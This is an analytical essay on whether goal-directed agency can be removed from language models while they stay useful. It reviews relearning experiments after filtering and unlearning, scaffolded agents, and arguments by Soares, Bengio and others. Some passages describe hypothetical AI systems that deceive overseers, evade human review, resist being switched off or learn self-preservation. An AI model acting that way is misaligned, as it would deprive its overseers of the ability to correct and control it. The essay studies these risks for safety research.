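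The most realistic test used the programming language Rust. Marosi and Antal filtered a 7-billion-parameter model's training text until only 3% of the usual Rust remained. The model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. When it continued training on ordinary unfiltered text, it closed half of this gap after 9.4 million tokens, only about 21,000 of which were Rust. Those 9.4 million tokens were 2.1% of what the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Closing three-quarters of the gap took 3.4% of what the unfiltered model had needed, and closing nine-tenths took 13%.

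The filtered model's ability to write working code also recovered. At first, 18% of its attempts at 212 small programming tasks compiled, compared with 45% of the unfiltered model's. After both models were trained on 500 million more tokens, the figures were 37% and 41%.

Part of the saving in the Rust test came from imperfect filtering, because the model had already read about 259,000 tokens of Rust that the filter missed. Including those tokens, it had read 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model when it closed half of the gap. But in 12 smaller models, the researchers removed Rust, astronomy or Chinese completely, and 11 of those models still closed half of the gap with 1.9–7.5% of the domain text that a new model would need.

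These small percentages are hard to compare with the two-thirds of Wikipedia's biology that the SGTM model needed. Shilov and colleagues required full recovery, whereas Marosi and Antal mostly measured the time to reach a fixed level or close half of the gap, and the Rust figures show how much longer the last part takes. Marosi and Antal's larger models had also made more general progress. Both results could hold for a frontier model, which might take a long time to recover all of its lost knowledge but very little time to recover a useful part.

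### Unlearned skills come back faster than skills never learned

Marosi and Antal also removed the ability to respond to checks from chess models that had already learned it. They left examples of the skill out of later training, trained the model to do worse on them, or scrambled its internal representation of check positions, as RMU does. They then restored the examples to training. Starting from the same score, models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as models that had once had it.

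Some of the unlearned models, those the researchers had trained to do worse at replying to check, recovered the skill without seeing any examples of it. Their king-safety score (the probability of a legal reply, compared with moves that leave the king in danger) recovered to 0.81–0.91 within 12 steps of ordinary training that left out replies to check. The score changed by less than 0.03 in models that had never learned the skill. The unlearned weights evidently still encoded the skill, and training on other moves was enough to restore it.

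The advantage was smaller where unlearning had removed less of the capability. In a test on English grammar, no removal method lowered the skill to the level of a model that had never learned it, and the never-taught models needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as many tokens as the others.

A few missed examples can also make a skill much easier to restore. Chess models that had kept 3% of the replies to check recovered with a quarter of the training needed by models that had kept none. Incomplete labels could therefore do more harm than a test right after deletion would show.

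Marosi and Antal did not test gradient routing. But SGTM and GRAM held up about as well as filtering in their own relearning tests, which suggests that a well-routed model behaves more like one that never learned the skill. This is probably the strongest argument for routing a capability during training over finding and removing it later. The advantage depends on keeping the capability out of the remaining parameters, so an ablation that leaves a backup elsewhere in the network would lose it.

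Developers who start with a finished model might get a similar benefit from distillation. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) proposed applying unlearning to a model, then training a new model to imitate its outputs. The new model starts from random parameters, so it cannot inherit knowledge that remains in the first model's parameters but does not affect its outputs. If those outputs reveal nothing about the removed skill, the new model should be as slow to learn it as a model that never had it. Distillation requires another large training run, however, which removes much of the appeal of editing a finished model.

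Even a model that never learned a skill may need only a small change to acquire it. In the chess models, Marosi and Antal restored the skill by training only small adapters or a single layer near the output, which took 1.3 to 7.4 times as many tokens as training every parameter. In one case, the weight change that restored the skill was only 1.5% of the weights' overall size. They added the same change to later checkpoints of that training run, and it restored the skill in all of them without further training. Someone who restored a capability in one version of a model might therefore be able to restore it in later versions with almost no additional work.

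### Filtering can get stronger and easier to undo

Marosi and Antal describe a study in which Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered a medical domain out of the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering was more effective in larger models. But further training on the missing material could restore normal performance with less than 0.2% as many tokens as pretraining, and this share also fell as model size increased.

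The chess results explain how both can be true. With scale, a filtered model falls further behind an unfiltered one on the missing subject, but it also learns more of the general skills the subject depends on, so it needs less of the missing material to catch up. A developer would therefore see the removal improve with scale when testing the model as released, but weaken when testing how easily it relearns the subject.

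A falling share may not mean less data, since larger models are usually trained on far more text. Retraining also doesn't always undo filtering. O'Brien and colleagues, whose work Marosi and Antal also discuss, retrained filtered models of 6.9 billion parameters on 300 million tokens without undoing the filter's effect. However, those tokens equaled only 0.055% of the models' pretraining data, whereas the Rust model's recovery used up to 13%. Filtering, and probably routing, therefore seems to delay misuse and make it harder, by an amount that depends on who might retrain the model and how much data they have.

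### What would bring agency back?

No one has run a relearning test on agency in general, so we can only infer from these results what would happen. The chess experiments suggest that agency would return easily. A model trained without agentic transcripts would still learn from recipes and proofs how steps lead to outcomes. It might then resemble the chess models that had never been trained on a check, which could pick a sensible reply from the legal moves but had not learned that they had to reply. Such a model could identify the action that best serves a goal and lack only the tendency to take it, which a small amount of training might supply.

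Removing related material would help in principle. When Marosi and Antal also withheld examples of a related skill (avoiding moves that would expose the king), the contribution from the rest of the data fell by 63%. But agency pervades human writing, so removing everything related to it would leave hardly anything to train on.

Later training is the most likely way for agency to return. When developers use reinforcement learning on tasks such as fixing software, they reward the model for completing the task, which in effect supplies the missing examples. The two-weight model from the explanation of gradient routing shows why deletion doesn't prevent this. Once routing has put the skill into *b* and the developer has deleted *b*, the error is back to 1. If the next round of training rewards the right answer, *a* goes from 0 to 0.5 in one step and to 0.75 in two, because the mask that kept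 the skill out of *a* is no longer on.

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the model already produces, so it needs some successes to start from. In GRPO, the method on which GRAFT builds, a group of attempts that all fail provides no training signal, because every reward equals the average. With groups of eight, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts produces a group with at least one success about 0.8% of the time, compared with 57% for a model that succeeds once in ten. A thorough ablation could therefore make the first stage of training very slow. But a developer can get past that stage with easier tasks or a few recorded examples of success, and one who wanted a useful product would have a strong reason to do so.

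Roland and colleagues leave open how such training would affect GRAM's separation, but the effect may depend on whether the developer deletes the agency module before or after the training. If the developer deletes the module first, the remaining parameters will learn to pursue goals, because no others are left to do so. If the developer trains the complete model first, some of the new goal-directed behaviour may end up in the module, but only if routing continues during that training or absorption draws the behaviour there. GRAFT's results suggest that routing during later training can work, but they concern cheating, which is a much narrower target than agency.

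One chess result gives some reason to think that agency might return piecemeal. Marosi and Antal took the smallest of the models that had never seen a check and trained it on 3,072 replies to checks by a knight, which a player cannot block. The probability of a legal reply to such checks rose from 0.57 to 0.90. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, it fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.35. If agency works like this, a model retrained to pursue goals in software might remain passive in other settings. But the result comes from one run of a very small model, and larger models may well generalise more.

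A relearning test for agency would need an equivalent of the scrambled chess rule. Researchers could train an ablated model on a few goal-directed tasks and, separately, on an arbitrary habit that is equally hard for a new model to learn. If the ablated model learned to pursue goals much faster than it learned the habit, its other training had prepared it for agency, and a low score right after ablation would be weak evidence that the removal would last.

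### Supply from outside the weights

People can also restore some capabilities without changing the model's parameters. Shilov and colleagues expect that a model stripped of its biology knowledge could still use biology provided in the prompt, because researchers have found this weakness in models trained on filtered data. They regard removal as one layer of protection among several.

In an exchange accompanying a forum post on GRAM by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, someone asked whether removing knowledge would still be useful once models could work it out again or learn it from their prompts. The reply was that it would, because a model might have to read millions of tokens of virology to replace what it had lost, and a company running the model on its own servers could notice this and step in before the model gave a dangerous answer.

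That defence works much less well for agency. Someone who wants to replace a model's knowledge of virology has to supply a large amount of text, but they can supply a goal in one sentence. A company could not treat goals in prompts as a warning sign, because nearly every legitimate request contains one. If people can download a model and run it themselves, no company is monitoring their prompts.

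A scaffold can supply more than the goal. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), a philosophical paper on whether anything can be good or bad for an AI system, defines a language agent as a language model inside a larger program that keeps the agent's goals, beliefs, plans and observations in text files. The program controls when the model receives these files and what happens to its replies.

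Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant started with a short written description of their job, relationships and goals. As the inhabitants moved around, the program added what they observed to a running record. It used a language model, GPT-3.5, to rate how important each memory was and to draw general conclusions from them. The model then wrote a plan for the day, which it could revise when something happened. One inhabitant, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited the others, asked what they would like to do there and worked their suggestions into the plans.

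GPT-3.5 could not remember anything from one call to the next, and its weights contained no wish to hold a party. The program supplied the persistence and the goal. But the model still had to do much of the work:

| What the agent needs | What the program can supply | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | A sentence in each prompt | Choose actions that serve it |
| Memory | A file of past events | Judge which events matter now |
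| Repeated action | A loop that keeps calling the model | Adjust the plan when something goes wrong |
| Tools | Access to a browser or command line | Write usable commands and interpret the results |

An ablation can prevent this kind of agency only by damaging one of the abilities in the right-hand column. A model that could not choose actions that serve a stated goal, for example, could not give advice about how to reach one either. Even a model with only some of these abilities might be enough, since a program could do part of the work by breaking a task into smaller questions and using a conventional search to combine the answers.

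Bengio and colleagues discuss the same problem for their Scientist AI, which they designed to estimate the probability of answers without pursuing goals. They accept that a user could turn it into an agent, on purpose or by accident. The user would repeatedly ask what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and a program would carry out the answers. Including new observations in each question could give the system situational awareness, and feeding its earlier answers back to it would let it update its knowledge from one question to the next.

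This route requires only the ability to predict what agents do, which Bengio and colleagues want the system to have. A language model that had lost its own goal-directedness but could still write a convincing schemer in a novel could be used in the same way. If a scaffold repeatedly prompted the model to predict the schemer's next action and then carried it out, nobody would be protected by the fact that the model was only describing an agent.

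Their design includes several precautions against this. The system keeps no memory of earlier questions, so identical questions get identical answers. Users can avoid mentioning the system in a question, or ask what would happen in a hypothetical world where its answer had no effect. A second copy of the system can estimate how likely an answer is to cause harm, and block it if the risk is too high. These measures could work for a developer who controls how people use the system, but someone who has the weights could leave out the second copy and add a memory. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures are not enough, and also call for laws and international agreements.

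An administrator can read, change or delete a goal written in a text file, and a monitor can check whether the agent's actions fit it. Nobody can yet do this reliably for goals that training has put in a model's weights. Removing those goals could therefore be worthwhile even if any competent programmer could turn the model back into an agent.

But training can also move goals from a scaffold into the weights. Every run of a scaffolded agent produces a transcript of a system pursuing a goal over many steps, and developers like to train on successful transcripts because they improve performance. If the Rust and chess results carry over, a fairly small number of these could teach an ablated model to do by itself what the scaffold did for it. To keep agency out of the weights, a developer would have to leave such transcripts out of all later training or route them to another removable part.

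## Can a model lose agency and still do useful tasks?

Keeping agency out of a model throughout its later training would be worthwhile only if the model could still do work that people want. Some researchers expect that it could, because knowing how to reach an outcome is different from trying to reach it. Others think this difference disappears on long and difficult tasks. No known model settles the question, so the evidence is mostly arguments, plus a few experiments run for other reasons.

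### Predicting without pursuing

Bengio and colleagues make the most detailed case for separating competence from agency. Their design, the Scientist AI, is meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals. A world model generates causal theories and gives more weight to those that are shorter and fit the data better. A neural network called the inference machine then estimates the probability that an answer is correct, using a weighted average over the theories. Suppose two equally short theories explain a server's crashes equally well, but only one implies that a restart would destroy data. An ordinarily trained model may settle on either theory and answer confidently, while the Scientist AI should put the chance of losing data at about one half.

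Bengio and colleagues argue that this prevents the system from having aims of its own. Given the theories, each question has one correct probability, so the system can't choose an answer to influence the reader. Its training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards it for what happens in the world after it answers.

They also describe where this could fail. A trained network only approximates the correct probabilities, and a question that assumes something impossible has no single right answer. Some forecasts also make themselves true. A prediction that a bank will fail may start the run that ruins it, while a prediction that it will survive may turn out just as accurate. A system that only made accurate predictions would then still be choosing whether the bank fails.

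The Scientist AI could do a good deal of scientific work by proposing theories and choosing the experiments that would best distinguish them. People would run the experiments, and the results would go back into the data. The Scientist AI is less suited to users who want a plan. Bengio and colleagues warn that asking for one could bring back some of the dangers of agency, because selecting the plans most likely to succeed resembles maximising a reward and may exploit the same loopholes.

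The design is weak support for ablation, because it avoids agency from the start instead of removing it. In 2025 it was still a research plan. Researchers had tried the inference methods it relies on only in particular fields, with theories short enough for a network much smaller than a frontier model to generate. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would fine-tune an existing model to estimate how much harm another AI's proposed actions might do, and block the riskiest ones. This may be the more practical use, but the AI doing the work would still be an agent.

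### Specialists with something missing

A developer could also leave a model's agency intact and remove knowledge that dangerous plans would need. Some gradient routing researchers imagine a physics assistant that converses well but knows nothing about human society, computer security or its own situation. They would route a few central concepts about people to a removable part of the model and rely on absorption to draw in the rest.

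Removing knowledge is different from removing agency. The physics assistant could still plan an experiment, notice that it had failed and try another. It would have less of the intelligence pillar in one area, but as much goal-directedness as before. Knowledge is an easier target than agency because routing has worked best on knowledge so far, and the developer would not need a definition of agency to label the data. But removing knowledge would protect people only against plans that depend on it.

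It is hard to guess how much knowledge a specialized model can lose and still do its job. Human expertise can be surprisingly narrow. A good mathematician, for example, may struggle to write a simple program. But an assistant that explains physics needs some knowledge of people to work out what its listener has misunderstood. Knowledge of the assistant's own situation is also easy to restore, because a prompt that lists its tools and users supplies much of what the developer deleted.

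### Does finishing a long task require wanting something?

Nate Soares makes the best-known argument against separating agency from usefulness in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, in which a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is happening inside it. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might say so of one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in.

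Soares argues that any long plan will run into surprises, because the world is large and mostly out of sight. To reach its original target reliably, a system must keep returning to it after each surprise instead of switching to a new one, which is what Soares means by wanting. Soares calls this claim almost a tautology and treats wanting as a matter of degree. If the argument is right, an ablation that removed goal-directedness would also remove the ability to finish long tasks, because planning, persistence and recovery from setbacks make up much of agency.

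Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans want good meals and the admiration of friends, and they invented birth control. An AI might similarly acquire a mix of aims that merely went along with success in training. The useless keys that GPT-OSS-20B collected in its maze could be a small example. An AI with such aims would pursue them using its skill at getting around obstacles, including anyone trying to switch it off.

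Critics accept much of the first claim but doubt that it matters. If someone asks a language model how to achieve X, it will suggest ways around the obstacles, and it will do the same for Y. In the behaviourist sense it wants both, but whoever writes the prompt decides which. The usual arguments about AI risk concern aims that users can't change or test for. The critics say that Soares switches between two meanings of "want", showing that a system wants things in the harmless sense and then warning about the other.

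The two sides also disagree about whether a person could get long-term results by asking an AI for one step at a time. Soares's defenders say that nobody can write out a long plan in advance. If each step of a project has three possible results, a 20-step plan needs 3²⁰ branches, or about 3.5 billion. They conclude that the AI has to see each result before it chooses the next step, and that calling such an AI an oracle makes it no safer. The critics see no important difference between asking the AI once and asking it 20 times.

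I think the critics have the better of this exchange, though the answer depends on training.

The more a developer rewards a model for the outcome of a six-month project, the more training favors pursuing that outcome. If a reviewer instead rates each hour's work by how sensible it looks, the model mainly learns to do work that looks sensible, and the reviewer supplies the long-term goal. Similarly, an employee who cares only about satisfying the manager this week can contribute to a ten-year project if somebody higher up wants it finished. However, reviewers will mark down good steps they don't understand, and nobody knows how much that would reduce performance.

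A later review of Soares's post calls its main point correct but obvious, and describes some ways to avoid the problem. An AI could want to finish a task but want more strongly to act with integrity when the two conflict. Or developers could design the AI's desire to finish the task so that it doesn't extend to turning on them. Both would leave the AI fully agentic. Only the remaining suggestion, to keep people in the loop and not build systems that pursue long-term goals alone, reduces agency.

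AI was poor at long tasks when Soares wrote, but it has since improved. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent achievements the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. A system that can do this must recover from many setbacks, so it wants things in the behaviourist sense, as Soares predicted. The length of the task doesn't show whether the system also has aims that a different prompt would not change.

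Some statistical evidence also suggests that long tasks draw on the skills that make up agency. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* proposes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie performance on long tasks. Scores on a simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems for models to fix. Three other simple tests had correlations above 0.8. These results are preliminary, and models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others, so the correlation doesn't show that a model would get worse at fixing software if it lost its adaptability. Ablating whatever supports adaptability in a single model would be a more direct test.

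### Harm without a harmful part

In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Soares argues that a developer may find no harmful part to remove. The post treats deception as one example of a broader problem. If misleading the operators would help an AI achieve its objectives, that is a fact about the world, not about the AI, and a system that is good at noticing and using helpful facts will tend to find it. It can do so by combining general habits of thought, such as looking at a problem from another angle or solving a simplified version first, none of which is deceptive by itself.

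Soares argues that training an AI to avoid obviously deceptive thoughts would barely reduce its usefulness, because few tasks need them, but that training it not to combine useful habits in new ways would severely limit what it could do. An AI might therefore seem honest while its abilities were limited, and stop being honest as they grew. Soares was criticising plans to penalise deception, but the argument applies equally to ablation, because a developer could delete every neuron that represents lying and leave all the general habits in place.

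It also raises a problem for specialists that know nothing about people. In Soares's illustration, which the post calls fanciful, an AI that cannot think about its overseers notices only that some of its requests are delayed, and looks for a way to avoid the delays. It ends up evading human review without knowing it.

Commenting on a draft, alignment researcher Mark Xu objected that most people who want honest AI would train it to report its own reasoning faithfully, and that the AI in the story doesn't seem to understand the consequences of its actions. Xu also asked why the AI would get around its restrictions so elaborately when something more mundane would do. Soares accepted that this question was fair, but replied that training an AI to report its reasoning has a similar weakness, since the AI may understand its reasoning perfectly well and not care about reporting it.

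*Thoughts on solving deep deception* also says that a system can mislead people without ever thinking about how to deceive them. In its example, a population of evolving organisms misled its overseer, although the deception came more from the set-up than from the organisms. The overseer eventually solved the problem by watching for the specific outcome they wanted to prevent and stopping it when it began. This method requires knowing which outcome to watch for, but not finding a deceptive part.

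Soares describes two possible solutions. The first is to make it false that deceiving the operators would serve the AI's goals. This gives some support to removing agency, because a model with no goals of its own would meet that condition. The second is to ensure that the AI never combines its habits in a way that exploits the usefulness of deception, which Soares thinks would take a far deeper understanding of the AI's workings than anyone has. The argument is therefore a much stronger objection to deleting deceptive strategies than to deleting acquired goals. But a user can supply a new goal in a prompt, and deception will help with some goals.

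### The price of shared parts

Cloud and colleagues give two reasons why capabilities become entangled. Many kinds of training may strengthen the same capability, as they presumably do with persistence, or a wanted task and an unwanted one may need some of the same skills. For example, they write that if a developer filters out only texts about biological weapons, the model may still learn enough from general biology to build a weapon, but filtering out general biology would make the model useless to biologists.

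Suppose that fixing software requires reading code, breaking a problem into parts and trying another approach after a failure. Suppose also that evading human control requires the last two skills plus knowledge of how people supervise AI. Deleting that knowledge would prevent evasion without making the model worse at fixing software. But if evasion requires only the two shared skills, as *Deep Deceptiveness* suggests it might, any deletion that prevents it would also make the model worse at fixing software.

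Routing could give a network separate copies of a shared skill, as it did with navigation in the Diamond and Ghost experiment. Separate copies make deletion less damaging, but the remaining copy can serve either purpose.

Cloud and colleagues say that gradient routing could, in principle, isolate a narrower set of capabilities than filtering can. They concede in a footnote that removing a capability may necessarily harm others entangled with it, and claim only that routing plausibly offers a more efficient trade-off. SGTM's results on Wikipedia are consistent with this claim.

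They also suggest keeping the isolated part and monitoring it, since strong activity there would show that the model was using the capability. If that capability were agency, the monitor would flag an assistant whenever it did its job. Monitoring might still be useful on requests that shouldn't need much agency, such as translating a letter.

### What compression damages

Engineers already compress language models to make them cheaper to run, accepting some damage. Quantisation stores each parameter with less precision, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. Pruning for this purpose removes the parameters that seem to matter least, without targeting any particular behaviour. In *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 small and medium-sized models to measure how compression affects the skills that agents need.

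Quantisation to 4 bits reduced performance on tool use and workflow generation (breaking a task into a sequence of steps) by 1–3%. Accuracy fell by 10–15% on simulated applications, such as science experiments and text adventures. This difference is consistent with compression damaging agency while sparing the skills it draws on, but does not establish it.

But small drops in reliability compound over a long task. If compression makes each of ten steps 1.5% less likely to succeed, the chance of completing all ten falls by 14%, since 0.985¹⁰ is about 0.86. This can happen without damage to any mechanism specific to agency. A targeted ablation could also make a model fail at long tasks just by making it slightly worse at everything, and a developer who tested only long tasks might wrongly conclude that the ablation had removed agency.

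A more interesting result came from a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning. It did better than the original on traditional reasoning tasks but much worse as an agent:

| Test | Original | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools (accuracy) | 70% | 43.6% |
| Writing workflows (F1 score) | 44% | 20% |
| Planning games (progress) | 33% | 1% |

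Model size doesn't explain the result in the last row, because a quantised model with less than half as many parameters reached 23%. Dong and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 had little agent training to pass on, and that a small model has to give up some skills to make room for others. If they are right, a model can gain intelligence while losing much of its ability to act, which is what supporters of separation hope for.

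The result is weaker than it looks. On a test that required very long answers, the reasoning version scored close to zero on both mathematics and general knowledge, where the original had scored 61% and 64%, so the damage evidently went beyond agency. In other tests, compression harmed answers in JSON, a strict format that software can read, more than answers in ordinary text. An agent that knows what to do will still fail if it gets the format wrong. None of these tests measured whether a model had goals, so the reasoning version may have lost only the skills for pursuing them.

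On tasks that needed fine-grained understanding of language and complex reasoning, quantisation reduced a 3-billion-parameter model's performance by up to half but barely affected a 32-billion-parameter model. Dong and colleagues think that larger models have spare capacity, which suggests that an ablation would have to be more thorough in a large model to remove anything.

### One bug and three kinds of help

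A model could keep a reduced form of agency instead of losing all of it. It might be an oracle, which knows and predicts but has no identity or goals. It might be a delegate, which acts for a user by modelling that user's identity and has no identity of its own. Or it might be a tool, which carries out a standard process the same way for everyone.

Suppose a shop's website puts the wrong date on some orders placed late in the evening. Someone has to reproduce the fault, find its cause, change the code and test the change, probably more than once. The three forms divide this work differently:

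| Component of agency | Oracle | Delegate | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Model suggests the next step when asked | Model plans the whole repair | Designers fix the steps in advance |
| Keeping track of the goal | Developer | Model | Surrounding program |
| Recovering from setbacks | Developer asks again | Model tries something else | Program retries, then calls a person |
| Using software | Developer | Model | Model, within each step |
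| Modelling people | Only if the question requires it | Essential | Hardly needed |
| Choosing the goal | Developer | User | Designers |

The oracle could be very good at diagnosis. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a time-zone error and a faulty server clock, so deciding between them takes one bit of information. It might suggest placing a test order from another time zone, which would get the wrong date with 90% probability if the cause is the time-zone error and 10% if it is the clock. This test yields 0.53 bits on average. Restarting the server would yield less than 0.01 bits if it had a 60% chance of clearing the fault in one case and 50% in the other. The developer runs the better test, reports the result and asks what to do next. This is the Scientist AI's method of choosing experiments. It doesn't require the model to be persistent, but it takes up the developer's time at every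 step.

The delegate could do the entire repair overnight. It would keep nearly every component of agency and lack only goals of its own, so its safety would depend on how well it understood the user. If the corrected code failed an old test, the delegate would have to judge whether the user would want it to change the test. It should also stop when told to, because stopping is then what the user wants. But it might model the user too faithfully. Bengio and colleagues warn that even ordinary human self-preservation could be dangerous in a very capable agent, and a delegate that learned to act like its user might also learn to preserve itself.

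The tool would run the same procedure on every bug report. It might reproduce the fault, search for the cause, propose a change, run the tests, and pass the problem to a person after three failures. This would work well for common faults. But if the wrong dates came from a payment company's system, the procedure might not include checking that system, and nothing would lead the model to go beyond the procedure.

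Only some of this requires ablation. A developer can make a model mostly a tool through the program written around it, or mostly an oracle by withholding access to software. Removing acquired goals might still make an oracle's answers more trustworthy, since a model with its own goals could slant them. The delegate depends most on changing the model itself and is the hardest to produce, because the planning and persistence that serve the user's goals would serve the model's own goals equally well. GRAFT comes closest to making the necessary change, but only for a habit of cheating.

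### The pressure to remove the person

The oracle and the tool are safer partly because a person does some of the work, but that person's labor also makes them expensive. Genewein and colleagues point out that if AI automates most cognitive work cheaply, the tasks that still need humans become economic bottlenecks, which increases the pressure to automate them too. They conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold each year. Suppose fixing a bug with an oracle takes $20 of computing and $100 of a developer's time. Two years later, the computing would cost $1.25, and the developer's share of the total would rise from 83% to 99%.

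Genewein and colleagues note that the savings may be smaller if better models need much more computing. That would ease the pressure somewhat, but competition would remain. Bengio and colleagues argue that rivalry between companies, and between countries, already selects for more agentic and autonomous AI. A firm whose model waits for a developer after every test will fix bugs more slowly than one whose model continues by itself. The slower firm could easily catch up by using a short program to run the oracle's suggested tests and send back the results.

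Bengio and colleagues think countries can escape such a race only by coordinating. They hope that useful non-agentic systems would make this easier, because governments could then restrict the most dangerous agents without giving up most of the benefits of AI. That hope is more realistic the closer an oracle or a tool comes to matching a delegate on the work people will pay for, but none of the experiments so far has compared them.
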